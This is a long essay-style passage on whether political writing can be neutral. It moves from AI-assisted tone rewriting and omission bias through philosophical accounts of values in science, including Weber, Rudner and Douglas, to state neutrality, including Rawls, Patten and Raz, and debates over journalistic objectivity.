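One way around this is to have software find the passage and a person rewrite it. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task* does this for new Wikipedia editors. In a 2026 trial on four Wikipedias, including the English one, newcomers' completion rate was 38.7 percent higher than for the usual copy-editing task, and the quality of their edits didn't fall. The software mainly looks for praise and promotional language, so it can flag a phrase like "the fantastic senator" but not a missing objection.

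### Mild words and missing facts

Replacing strong words with milder ones may not change how readers see a text. In the first of two experiments in *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), a language model softened ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate". The 176 Republican participants found the softened headlines no more trustworthy or complete than the originals, and no less biased. The change also made this headline less accurate, because the article was about an executive order, which does more than criticise. Language models simulating the same readers wrongly predicted that the softening would work, so an editor who tested a draft only on simulated readers could be misled.

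In the second experiment, the model could change how a headline presented the issue. The same headline now read "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination". Conservatives trusted the new headlines more, thought them more complete and were more willing to engage with them, and the changes did not backfire among liberals. This doesn't show that the new headlines were more neutral. The instructions called for a style that suited conservatives, and "viewed as" made the attribution worse because it doesn't tell readers who holds the view.

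Selection is even harder to correct by rewording. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) defines media bias as a preference for some stories, facts, people or perspectives over others. When Joshi and colleagues examined 100 biased sentences that their system had missed, they attributed 46 of the misses to omission, 32 to the choice of sources and 22 to subtle framing. A program that reads only the sentence itself is unlikely to detect omission or the choice of sources, because that requires information about what else the writer could have reported.

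An article on the minimum wage can name every source, use "said" throughout, qualify each finding fairly and give opponents the last word, yet still mislead readers if it leaves out every study that found job losses. Its care in other respects makes it more convincing. A language model that adapts its answers to each reader could mislead in the same way through what it emphasises.

An editor has to look outside the text to find such gaps. In *What's in the News?*, Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2023) propose examining what articles include, what they omit and which sources they use together, partly by tracing reused text. Comparing a draft with the other side's coverage will reveal many missing facts, but not those that both sides ignore. *NewsLens* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to look for these too. In coverage of Kashmir, the system repeatedly found that neither side's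 framing addressed independent checks of the casualty figures or the prospects for a long-term diplomatic settlement. Every article leaves out most of what happened, so an editor still has to decide which missing facts matter.

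## Whether political facts can be reported without value judgements

Editors make value judgements when they decide which missing facts matter or whether the minimum wage deserves an article. Some critics conclude that nobody can report a political fact neutrally. The German sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, agreed that such choices involve value judgements but rejected that conclusion. He thought people may choose a question because of their values but should not let those values determine the answer.

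### Weber's rule

In a 1917 essay on ethical neutrality, included in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, Weber wrote that researchers select problems for their "value-relevance" but must solve them "non-evaluatively". Sympathy for low-paid workers may lead a reporter to investigate whether restaurants cut jobs, but it has no bearing on the answer. The reporter should publish that answer even if supporters of a higher minimum wage would rather not hear it. In *Science as a Vocation*, Weber called it a teacher's primary task to make students recognise "inconvenient" facts, meaning facts that are awkward for their own party.

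Weber thought facts could help people argue about values. A researcher can tell supporters of a $25 minimum wage what means they would need, what side effects to expect and whether their aims conflict, but can't prove that the aims are right. The researcher can't prove that a compromise such as $15 is right either. Weber called the middle way "just as undemonstrable scientifically" as the extremes.

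Max Weber knew that a speaker can push a political position while appearing only to state facts. He called letting the facts "speak for themselves" the most unfair way of doing it. He preferred openly passionate lecturers to calm ones who mixed facts with recommendations, because listeners could at least take the passion into account.

Weber was writing about lecture halls, where students had to sit in silence, and he named the press as a place where a professor was free to take sides. His rule therefore doesn't automatically apply to newspapers, but his reasons carry over fairly well to reference works, because someone reading an encyclopedia can't answer back either. Hammersley (2017) argues that Weber's proposal is mostly sound and that its critics have, for the most part, misunderstood it. Critics in Weber's day commonly misunderstood it too, objecting that choosing a subject involves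 an evaluation, which he had never denied.

### Where values enter a report

Topic choice is only one of the places where a writer's values can make a difference.

| Where values can enter | A choice in reporting on the minimum wage |
| --- | --- |
| Topic | Whether to investigate lost jobs or workers' rents |
| Concepts | Whether someone who loses half their hours has lost a job |
| Evidence | Whether to compare whole states or neighbouring counties |
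| Standard of proof | How strong the evidence must be before the article says that jobs disappeared |
| Use | Whether to cite the finding in an editorial against a bill |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, almost everyone accepts that values influence which problems researchers choose and what people do with the results. Philosophers disagree about the role of values in gathering evidence and accepting conclusions. Defenders of the "value-free ideal" want researchers to keep moral and political values out of both steps, though they welcome "cognitive" values such as accuracy and simplicity.

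Value judgements can enter the concepts behind a statistic before a reporter sees the numbers. The philosopher Julian Reiss points out that measures of national income treat a country as richer if its people buy services that people elsewhere get from their families or the government. If two parents stop looking after their own children and pay each other to look after the other's, national income rises, although the children get the same amount of care. The statement "the economy grew by 2 percent" therefore depends on a contestable decision about what to count.

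A figure can rest on contestable assumptions without being partisan. Richard Nixon's administration tied social security payments to the consumer price index so that rises would be automatic and not the result of political bargaining. The index rests on such assumptions, but agreeing on it in advance left the parties less to fight over each year.

### How sure a writer should be

The best-known argument that values also affect the standard of proof comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, he argued, but no evidence ever completely proves one, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison, but we can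 accept a batch of belt buckles on weaker evidence.

Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk: the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Rudner gave no formula, but elementary decision theory supplies one. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the cost of asserting it if it is false, and *B* the cost of withholding it if it is true. Then:

Expected cost of asserting = (1 − *p*) × *A*

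Expected cost of withholding = *p* × *B*

Asserting the claim has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pB*, which is the same as:

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

Suppose the research makes it 80 percent likely that "the policy reduced employment" is true. If printing a falsehood is as bad as withholding a truth, the threshold for printing is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and an editor may print the sentence. If printing a falsehood is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and the editor should leave it out. In the second case, the expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from printing the sentence and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from withholding it.

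An editor's politics can easily affect which error seems worse. A supporter of the minimum wage may worry more about a false report of job losses, because it could stop a pay rise for millions of people. An opponent may worry more about failing to report real job losses. Both could read the same studies, agree on a probability of 0.8, and honestly make opposite decisions about whether to print the sentence.

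An editor's values affect the decision to report a claim most when the evidence for it is middling. If a claim has a 0.99 probability of being true, an editor would leave it out only if they thought a false report was more than 99 times as bad as a missed truth. People with very different politics can therefore agree to print well-supported claims.

The formula also gives an odd result when the threshold is low. If withholding a truth is nine times as bad as printing a falsehood, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the editor could assert something that is probably false. A 20 percent chance that a bridge will collapse is a good reason to close it, but not to print "The bridge will collapse." So the calculation works better for actions than for plain assertions. Before asserting a claim, a journalist should at least require that it is more likely true than not. If it isn't, the journalist can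 still print a warning.

The philosopher Isaac Levi replied to Rudner that individual scientists don't have to weigh how serious a mistake would be, because they accept their profession's standards when they join it. Many fields, for instance, reject the hypothesis of no effect when a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur less than 5 percent of the time if that hypothesis were true. Somebody still had to choose the 5 percent, so Levi moves the value judgement to the profession rather than removing it. But a newsroom can use the same approach. If editors set one threshold in advance and apply it both to "the policy reduced employment" and to "the policy did not reduce employment", they can't demand stronger evidence for findings they dislike.

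### Douglas on values during the research

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument and extended it to earlier stages of research. Her main example is a series of experiments on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Experts looking at the same tissue samples disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Researchers also had to choose a method for estimating the effect of low doses from experiments with high ones. If they lean toward finding cancer, the government may restrict a harmless substance at great expense, and if they lean the other way, it may let people be poisoned. Douglas thinks researchers are responsible for considering such consequences, and that in these areas value-free science is "unacceptable science".

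She allows values an indirect role in science, where they help decide how much evidence is enough, but not a direct role, where they would substitute for evidence. By the same rule, an editor may demand another study before printing a damaging claim, but may not conclude that the claim is false because it would be damaging.

This distinction is sensible, though hard to enforce. Suppose a researcher who fears one conclusion picks a statistical model that makes it less likely. A critic can say this decides the result beforehand, even if the researcher calls it caution. *Values Bias and Replicability* raises the related worry that researchers with different values will choose different methods and reach inconsistent results. According to Dressel (2022), many specialists have nonetheless given up the value-free ideal, and inductive risk is one of the most prominent arguments against it.

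### Reporting a probability instead

Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 by denying that scientists need to accept hypotheses. He argued that they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. He added that a scientist can't set the right threshold for acceptance, because people will use the same finding for many purposes. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, gives the example of a treatment that a scientist tests on different groups. A probability of 0.95 may be enough to accept the hypothesis for one group, but probably not if the patients are all children.

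This reply suits journalism well because readers of the same article, such as a restaurant owner, a senator and an unemployed cook, may have different reasons to care about mistakes. If the reporter writes that there is about an 80 percent probability that the policy reduced employment, each reader can decide whether that is high enough to act on.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and that accepting hypotheses takes value judgements. This isn't quite right, since a person can be 80 percent confident of rain without adopting a second hypothesis about their own confidence. But researchers have to choose data and a model to produce a published estimate, and Douglas's point about the rats applies to those choices. In the dispute between Dube and Neumark, for example, the choice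 of population figures would change any probability based on the results.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. They have to communicate in some particular form, which she argues requires value judgements of its own. In *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, Hicks (2023) also denies that scientists can leave all thought of consequences to politicians, but considers it a bigger problem that scientists can reasonably disagree about method.

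### Hedging until nobody can reasonably object

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, offers a more flexible version of Jeffrey's reply, in which scientists don't have to give a probability if they lack a reliable one. They can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt by giving a range, saying that something is possible, or stating what follows from an assumption without endorsing the assumption. Betz wants the hedged claim to be as secure as facts that everyone relies on, such as that coal burns or that Africa is larger than Australia.

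Betz takes as his model the guidance that the IPCC gives to people writing its climate reports. It distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the worst, scientists hardly understand a process and should say so. In the next, they know whether something will rise or fall but not by how much. With more knowledge, they can give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and finally a full probability distribution. Authors who can't agree on a probability can give a range instead. A reporter could likewise write "The policy reduced employment, but researchers don't know by how much" if the evidence supported only that.

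Douglas objects that a statement of uncertainty can be wrong too, and that a scientist who calls it accurate enough is judging that any remaining error wouldn't matter much. Betz replies that a full admission of ignorance is well supported. It could still be mistaken, but that is equally true of the claim that coal burns, which people rely on anyway.

For the sentence about employment, the advice works out roughly as follows.

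| Approach | What a journalist might write |
| --- | --- |
| Rudner, if both mistakes are equally bad | The policy reduced employment. |
| Rudner, if a false report is nine times as bad | Nothing yet |
| Jeffrey | There is about an 80 percent chance that the policy reduced employment. |
| Betz | One method finds that employment fell and another finds no clear change. Researchers disagree about which to use. |

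Betz is right that a writer can nearly always retreat to a claim that no reasonable person doubts, but readers may learn very little from it. "It is possible that smoking causes cancer" is beyond reasonable doubt, but it is terrible health advice. Hedging more lowers the risk of error but raises the risk of being useless, and choosing between these risks is again a value judgement. Some critics fear that governments will ignore advice with too many qualifications, though Betz notes that these critics offer little detailed evidence.

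Stephen John further objects in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. Journalists do this all the time, for instance when they have to reduce a page of qualifications to an eight-word headline.

Hedging makes the value judgement less important, even if it can't eliminate it. Supporters and opponents of the minimum wage might dispute "The policy reduced employment", but both could accept the sentence in the last row of the table. For a claim that researchers dispute, a neutral article should usually use Betz's wording, or Jeffrey's if somebody has made a credible estimate. If a claim has a 99 percent probability of being true, the article should simply state it as fact.

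### Words that describe and judge at once

All of this assumes that a writer can state the claim in neutral words. "The guards were cruel" describes how the guards behaved but also condemns them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts like cruelty "thick", in contrast to "thin" ones such as good and wrong, which describe very little. Whether a thick concept applies depends on what the world is like, and when it does apply, it often gives people a reason to act. Hilary Putnam argued that because science uses such concepts, it can't fully separate facts from values.

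Loaded names such as "a living wage" are fairly easy to replace, but thick concepts such as cruelty can be harder. Instead of calling guards cruel, a reporter can write "The guards kept prisoners awake for four days and kicked anyone who fell asleep." Most readers will condemn the guards without being told to, and they learn more than the adjective would have told them. But a historian comparing forty prisons needs a word for what sleep deprivation, beatings and mock executions have in common. A list of physical acts won't do, because guards can always invent another. Some philosophers think only someone who understands why people condemn cruelty could recognise a new case of it.

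"Terrorist" is easier to replace in a report of a single attack. A reporter can write "A gunman killed eleven shoppers and demanded that the government free his allies", which covers the violence, the victims and the political aim. If a court later convicts the gunman of a terrorist offence, the reporter can say that too. The replacement takes more words, but it stops a writer from using "terrorist" only for violent people on one side.

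With "poverty", the usual solution is to define the word. One definition counts everybody whose income is below a fixed amount, adjusted for prices. Another counts everybody who has less than 60 percent of the median income. If all incomes doubled in real terms, poverty would fall under the first definition and stay the same under the second. Which definition people choose depends partly on whether they think poverty means lacking necessities or falling far behind one's neighbours, and their politics affect their answer. But a sentence such as "400,000 fewer people would be below the official poverty line" names the measure, so a reader who prefers another measure can still accept the statement.

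Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation in a thick concept, such as "rude", is part of its meaning. Philippa Foot argued that if an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it would be inconsistent to deny that it is rude. On this view, describing the act already commits the speaker to criticising it. R. M. Hare replied, in a version the encyclopedia gives, that if this argument worked for "rude", anyone who agreed that a dance was an overt sexual display would have to condemn it as lewd, and plainly they don't have to. Hare's argument seems stronger for a journalist's purposes, because a reader can accept the description and reject the verdict.

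John Dupré nevertheless thinks that replacing thick words often loses something, because we use them when the subject matters to us. This is a fair warning against replacing "cruel" with a bland word like "strict". The loss is less of a problem when a writer replaces "cruel" with the details.

Less obvious words need the same care. Weber objected to "adaptation", which sounds scientific but often hides approval. In his example, the Mormons who settled around Salt Lake came to far outnumber the Native Americans who had lived there before them. One person might call the settlers better adapted and mean that they were superior, while another might prefer the older way of life, and Weber thought no science could decide between them. An article that calls a higher minimum wage "progress" has the same problem unless it states the goal.

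### Whose position, and who can object

Standpoint theorists doubt that careful wording is enough, because a writer's social position affects what they notice. Donna Haraway argues that all knowledge is "situated", meaning that people always know things from a particular position. Sandra Harding adds that people with little power may see things that comfortable people overlook. She calls for "strong objectivity", which requires researchers to examine their own assumptions and institutions as rigorously as their subject. Feminist critics of science have also pointed to drug trials that included only men and studies of primate behaviour that concentrated on males.

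A reporter who has never worked for $7.25 an hour may ask whether employers cut jobs but not whether they started changing shifts at a day's notice. A cashier would be more likely to ask about the shifts. But a cashier can't tell from her own work how many jobs the policy eliminated across a state, and the owner of a struggling café also knows things that the reporter doesn't. Standpoint theory therefore seems most convincing as advice about whom to ask and what to investigate. It is much less helpful when two disadvantaged people disagree, and critics doubt that it applies much to physics.

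Helen Longino accepts that every researcher starts from assumptions, some of them political, and looks for objectivity in the community. In her account, a community's methods are objective to the degree that they permit "transformative criticism", which means criticism that can actually change what people believe and do. She gives four conditions:

- The community has recognised places for criticism, such as peer review.
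- Its members share some standards, so that they can judge an objection.
- They change their views and practices in response to criticism over time.
- Qualified members have equal intellectual authority.

The dispute between Dube and Neumark meets some of these conditions. The economists could hold political opinions and still challenge an assumption in the other side's study, as long as they had access to the data and a journal or website that would publish the objection. If every economist had shared the assumption, perhaps nobody would have noticed it, which is why Longino wants critics with different backgrounds.

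Longino's conditions don't guarantee a correct answer, because a whole community can overlook the same thing. The word "qualified" also raises the familiar problem of whose disagreements count. Still, she explains how biased people can produce a reasonably fair body of work, and she requires much less of a writer than having no perspective.

### Why a value judgement need not take a side

These arguments do not refute the claim that values always enter somewhere. Even "The federal minimum wage is $7.25" appears in an article only because somebody thought it worth knowing. Weber agreed, and added that no science can prove that its own results are worth knowing.

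But it doesn't follow that every report favours a political side. A value judgement does that only if it changes the report in a way that helps one side against another, and many don't. Supporters and opponents of the minimum wage both care whether workers lose their jobs, so an editor who investigates the question for that reason has not taken a side. The two sides may also disagree about how serious different errors would be and still agree to print a claim that is 99 percent likely.

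Some value judgements do favour a side. An editor might demand 90 percent certainty before reporting job losses but only 60 percent before reporting higher pay. A critic who suspects this can ask whether the editor would have printed the same sentence if it had helped the other side. Weber replied to those who thought such self-restraint impossible that teachers also make factual mistakes, and nobody takes this as a reason to stop looking for the truth.

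## Whether neutrality is itself a political position

Even if an editor's value judgements don't help either party, the decision to be neutral might itself be political, since a theocrat or a Stalinist wouldn't make it. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) raise this problem for language models in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They make four arguments against it, and take much of their case from political philosophy.

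| | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values | Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and autonomy. Some political views reject those values. | Anyone who is neutral has sided against those views. |
| Midpoint | A neutral position would have to lie between left and right. The positions there are moderate, and moderates have politics too. | No position is neutral. |
| Inaction | Someone who stays out of a dispute leaves the result to the parties' own strength. The stronger party then tends to win. | Staying out favours the stronger party. |
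| Aim and effect | Neutrality must concern either aims or effects. Neutral aims can have unequal effects, aims are hard to see, and effects are hard to predict. | Nobody can establish that an act was neutral. |

Fisher and colleagues add the technical argument that developers train models on biased text and human ratings, and that a model's answers vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose a hundred people ask a model about the minimum wage, and fifty get an argument for raising it while the other fifty get an argument against. The model is neutral on average, but every person got a one-sided answer. This is a good reason to check individual answers as well as averages, but it doesn't show that a model can't write a balanced answer each time. Despite their title, Fisher and colleagues want developers to approximate neutrality and propose eight techniques for doing so.

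### What Rawls asked of the state

Most of the philosophy behind these arguments is about governments. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls started from the fact that people in free societies disagree about religion, morality and how to live, and will probably go on disagreeing. He called a person's general view of such matters a comprehensive doctrine. Catholicism is one, and so is Mill's belief that people flourish by choosing their own way of life. Rawls thought the state should do nothing "intended to favor or promote" one of these doctrines over another. A Catholic and a follower of Mill could both support freedom of speech for their own reasons, and the state wouldn't have to say whose reasons were right.

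Rawls didn't promise that every doctrine would do equally well. Freedom of religion, for example, makes it harder for a strict sect to keep its members, and he thought it futile to try to cancel out such effects.

Fisher and colleagues assume that the principles of state neutrality also apply to private companies. This is only partly true, because a state can force people to obey and pay. In *Liberal Neutrality*, the philosopher Alan Patten imagines a local authority that taxes everyone to build an expensive lacrosse facility and does nothing comparable for other pursuits. This is unfair to residents who wanted to spend the money on their own interests. Patten argues that governments therefore have a reason to be neutral that doesn't apply in the same way to individuals. A reader who dislikes an encyclopedia can stop reading it, so a publisher's duty to be neutral comes mostly from what it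 has led its readers to expect. The BBC is closer to the lacrosse case, since British households must pay for a licence to watch live television on any channel.

In another respect, Rawls asks less of the state than readers ask of an encyclopedia. He wanted the state to be neutral between views of the good life, but not between theories of justice, and his own theory favours the worst-off. The minimum wage is a dispute about justice, so his neutrality doesn't cover it. In a review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Michael Sandel (1994) points out that people disagree about taxes, immigration and health care as well as about religion, and doubts that Rawls can justify treating the two kinds of disagreement so differently. An encyclopedia that followed Rawls could treat Catholics and atheists fairly and still recommend a tax rate. Editors can borrow some of his distinctions, but they need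 a rule that also covers disputes about justice.

### Whether a value behind a text makes it partial

Patten accepts that neutrality rests on values that aren't neutral, and so calls it a "downstream" value. In Patten's example, the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. This motive favours Sweden, but neither party to the dispute. Similarly, an editor may present both cases on the minimum wage out of respect for readers' autonomy. That respect helps neither side, so the text can still be neutral about wages. A value makes a text partial only if the dispute is partly about that value or if it changes what the text says about the parties.

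Some disputes are about autonomy. In *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification in Rawls and Mill*, Rudisill discusses what Mill called the Calvinistic theory, the view that all human good consists in obeying God and that self-will is the great offence. Someone who believes this won't regard disagreement about the good life as reasonable, and won't want a state that accommodates it. Rudisill concludes that neither Mill nor Rawls can be neutral toward such a person.

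An encyclopedia article on whether believers should read heretical books could present a Calvinist's arguments against reading them accurately and at their best. The Calvinist might agree that the article was accurate but would still object that it invites readers to decide for themselves. So the text can describe this dispute neutrally, but publishing it takes a side on whether people should hear both cases. Few political disputes are like this, since people can oppose a $17 minimum wage, for example, without rejecting personal choice.

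Sandel argues that setting a moral question aside can presuppose an answer to it. In 1858 Senator Stephen Douglas wanted the national government to take no view on slavery and let each territory decide, and he said he didn't care whether slavery was "voted up or voted down". Abraham Lincoln replied that only a person who saw nothing wrong in slavery could take that attitude. Sandel thinks the same problem affects laws that leave abortion to each woman's conscience. If the Catholic Church is right about the moral status of a fetus, such a law permits something like murder. Sandel concludes that defenders of such laws have to argue that a fetus is morally different from a child, not that abortion should be illegal.

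This argument is persuasive about laws, because a territory either permits slavery or doesn't, and Douglas's policy let settlers vote to enslave people. An article that reports what Lincoln and Douglas said doesn't enslave or free anyone. But the writer still has to decide whether to treat a question as open, and Lincoln's reply shows why disagreement alone is a poor reason to do so.

### Why there is no point halfway

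Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, expresses the midpoint argument in numbers. Suppose one person wants a state to supply −4 units of some good and another wants 6. The state can be neutral by supplying 1 unit, which is five away from each preference. If a third person wants exactly 1 unit, the same choice fully satisfies that person but not the other two, and no amount is equally far from all three preferences.

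The minimum wage has the same problem. The midpoint of $7.25 and $25, about $16.13, is nearly $9 from each but less than $1 from the $17 that many Democrats want. Iwasa notes that a state could get closer to neutrality by choosing an absurd number. A minimum of $1,000 an hour, which nobody would want, would be almost equally far from all three proposals.

Iwasa's argument refutes the view that compromise is neutral, but Sanger already rejects that view. Iwasa also assumes that the neutral party has to choose a number. Congress has to, because the minimum stays at $7.25 if it does nothing, but a writer can describe all three proposals without recommending any.

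Writers face a version of Iwasa's problem when they divide something scarce, such as 1,000 words. Words are easier to share than a single wage, because three proposals can get about 333 each. Editors may still dispute whether equal shares are fair.

### The father, Uruguay and the baseline

The best-known example of neutrality favouring the stronger side comes from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children are quarrelling, and each asks their father for support. The older and stronger child will win whether the father refuses to intervene or helps both equally.

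In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), an influential philosophical attack on state neutrality, Joseph Raz discusses a father whose children are quarrelling, one of them weaker than the other. According to Iwasa, Raz uses the example to show that neutrality and fairness are different things. If the father stays out of the quarrel, he is neutral but unfair to the weaker child. Since the father can be neutral, the example shows that neutrality is sometimes the wrong choice, not that it is impossible. That is a good objection to a newspaper that ignores a dispute between a large employer and its cleaners.

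The objection is weaker against an article that presents both cases. If the employer has a press office and the cleaners don't, a reporter who gives each side its best arguments reduces the employer's advantage. A supporter of the cleaners may want the reporter to do more, but can't fairly call this inaction.

Raz gives a different example to support the claim that neutrality is impossible. When Somalia and Ethiopia were at war, Uruguay had no commercial relations with either country. Suppose Uruguay could have exported something useful to both, but only one of them was short of it. If withholding the goods hinders that country, Uruguay has to start exporting to be neutral. Yet most people would say that a country breaks its neutrality if it starts to supply one side with military materials after the fighting begins. Raz concludes that whether a country is neutral depends on the baseline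 against which we measure help and hindrance, and that we have no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another.

The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the warring countries' expectations set a baseline. They went to war with some idea of who would supply them, and Uruguay doesn't hinder anyone by withholding supplies nobody expected from it. Iwasa objects that rational people can have different expectations in the same circumstances. This may be a problem for wars, but a publisher can settle expectations in advance. If an encyclopedia announces that its articles on proposed laws will give the main arguments on each side, both sides know what to expect and can complain if they don't get it.

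The baseline also helps to explain why two readings of Raz seem to conflict. Fisher and colleagues quote him as saying that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and take this as encouragement to approximate it. Iwasa reads him as arguing that a state can't approximate it. Both ideas make sense if degrees of neutrality depend on a baseline. Suppose one article on measles vaccination divides 1,000 words equally and another gives the sceptics 100. The first is more neutral if the baseline is equal space, but the second is more neutral if the baseline is public opinion. Editors who have agreed on a baseline can make an article more neutral, but they can't use the same measurements to show that they chose the right baseline.

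Raz also doubted that neutrality was desirable. He argued that many cherished parts of a culture would struggle to survive without public support, and that a state may discourage ways of life that are worthless or demeaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a compromise his supporters could accept, in which the state is neutral only between ideals that reason can't rank. This is close to Hand's criterion for teachers and has the same drawback, since somebody has to do the ranking. A reference work has less need to rank ways of life than a government does, because describing one takes little effort and doesn't oblige anyone to fund it.

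### Neutral aims and unequal effects

We could judge whether a policy is neutral by why the state adopted it, what it does or what follows from it. Patten distinguishes four kinds of neutrality on this basis, and each has a rough equivalent in publishing.

| Kind of neutrality | How a newspaper would violate it |
| --- | --- |
| Aim | It covers a wage bill in order to help the bill pass |
| Justification | It chooses its coverage because the editor thinks one side has better values |
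| Effect | Its coverage helps one side more than the other, and it does nothing to offset this |
| Treatment | It checks one side's figures and prints the other side's unchecked |

Patten thinks that neutral aims and justifications aren't enough to make a policy neutral. A government might give the majority's church official status only because the church's support would make the government more effective. The aim and the reason have nothing to do with the value of the religion, but most people would deny that the policy is neutral. A newspaper that flatters the larger party to sell more copies is in a similar position, since it may not care who wins.

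Neutrality of effect is too strict a standard, because hardly anything satisfies it. Patten imagines a public field that any group may book for the team sport of its choice. Hundreds of residents want to play softball and only a few want to play cricket, so the cricketers never form a team. The policy helps softball much more, but it gives both groups the same right to the field. Patten calls this neutrality of treatment and prefers it to the other kinds.

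*Neutrality, Political* suggests that whether an article should treat the sides equally or affect their support equally depends on why people want neutrality. If an encyclopedia is meant to let readers judge for themselves, its editors can't also require that readers end up evenly divided. Suppose 100 readers are split evenly on the minimum wage, and after reading a balanced article 60 of them support a rise. To restore the even split, the editor would have to treat the sides unequally, by cutting some of the supporters' evidence or padding the opponents' case.

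An article isn't biased merely because its facts help one side more. Sofianopoulos (1995), in *Three Views of Political Philosophizing and the Idea of State Neutrality*, makes the same point about football. A referee who penalises one team may cause its defeat, but is still neutral if the team broke the rules. Sanger says something similar about science textbooks. Most of the evidence in them will support human-caused global warming because most of the science does, and he attributes any bias there to the subject matter rather than the writer.

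A slanted editor can abuse this defence by choosing facts that favour one side and then attributing the result to the facts. A referee who penalises only one team's fouls is biased in the same way, even if every call is correct. To use the defence honestly, an editor has to look for facts that would help the other side and print them on the same terms. If every article on wages, guns and immigration moves readers in the same direction, the editor should check the selection again.

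Fisher and colleagues are right that nobody can see an editor's aims directly or predict every effect of an article. But an article can be neutral even if nobody can prove it. How a newspaper treats each side is also much easier to observe than its aims, since anyone can count how many of each side's figures it checked.

### American neutrality and British readers

Sanger raises a different difficulty by imagining a Briton who finds even a balanced American article on gun rights biased. He agrees with the Briton, and adds that a Catholic encyclopedia could be fair to liberation theologians and conservatives while favouring Catholicism throughout. He doesn't think this defeats his policy, and suspects that an encyclopedia written for every culture at once might interest only a few scholars. He accepts that neutrality comes in degrees, and argues that "good enough" neutrality plainly exists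 because we have all read articles whose author's opinion we couldn't guess.

This is a reasonable answer to people who say that bias always shows, but it doesn't fully answer the Briton, because readers judge an author's opinion against the range of opinions they know. An American may be unable to tell whether the writer is a Republican or a Democrat, and still not notice that both parties assume ordinary citizens may own handguns.

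Some political philosophers build this limit into the definition. In *Identity Claims*, Balint (2015) describes neutrality as an ideal that can guide action even though nobody can fully realise it. He adds that it makes sense only in relation to a particular range of things. Discussing Balint's work in *Accommodating toleration*, Laegaard explains that, on this view, states' inability to be perfectly neutral is no objection to neutrality. Choosing the range is still a political judgement, and we can't derive it from the idea of neutrality. But once a writer has chosen the range, readers from any country can check whether the article misquotes anyone within it.

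A writer can also state the assumption. The article on guns could mention that the Supreme Court has read the Constitution as protecting an individual right to own a gun, and that Britain banned almost all private handguns after a 1996 school massacre. The British reader will probably still dislike the American debate but can see what the article assumes, and American readers may learn that other countries don't share the assumption.

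### Moral clarity in the newsroom

The reporter Wesley Lowery made the case against neutral journalism in a *New York Times* essay, *A Reckoning Over Objectivity, Led by Black Journalists*, in June 2020, a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Lowery, who had worked on *The Washington Post*'s prize-winning database of police shootings, argued that mostly white editors had decided what counted as neutral and had tried not to offend white readers. He concluded that news that looked objective rested on many subjective choices about which stories to cover and whom to quote.

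Lowery wanted journalists to work with "moral clarity" instead. He objected to the phrase "officer-involved shooting" and preferred to say that the police shot someone. He also thought that when a politician uses racist stereotypes, reporters should say so plainly and give the evidence. He still wanted reporters to seek out people they disagree with and to put hard questions to people they agree with.

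Some of this is better neutral writing, even if it is called something else. "The police shot someone" makes clear who fired, and a police chief could hardly call it false. "Racist" is more difficult because, like "cruel", it both describes and judges, so people who agree about what a politician said may disagree about whether the word applies.

Other journalists have since joined Lowery in rejecting the old standard. Leonard Downie, the *Post* editor who had stopped voting, and Andrew Heyward, a former president of CBS News, interviewed more than 75 journalists and other experts for *Beyond Objectivity* (2023). Many thought objectivity had become a misleading ideal. Downie said he had never been sure what the word meant and had aimed instead for accuracy, fairness and nonpartisanship.

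Martin Baron, a later editor of the *Post* and Lowery's former boss, replied in March 2023 with *We want objective judges and doctors. Why not journalists too?* He argued that people expect judges and doctors to set aside their preconceptions and look at the evidence, and should expect the same of reporters. If journalists have often failed to do this, he thought, they need the standard more. But he denied that objectivity means neutrality or false balance, and said reporters should begin with an open mind, investigate thoroughly and then say plainly what they have found.

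Baron and Lowery therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. In 2019 Baron's own newspaper described tweets by Donald Trump as racist after he told four congresswomen of colour to "go back" to the places they came from. The two men differ mainly on how much a reporter should take as settled before reporting starts.

A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of *The New York Times*, focused on this point in *Journalism's Essential Value*, a May 2023 essay in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. He prefers the word "independence" to "objectivity". An independent reporter tries to find out what happened without assuming they already know, and publishes the answer even if it clears someone readers consider a villain. In Patten's terms, this requires neutral aims and equal treatment but accepts unequal effects.

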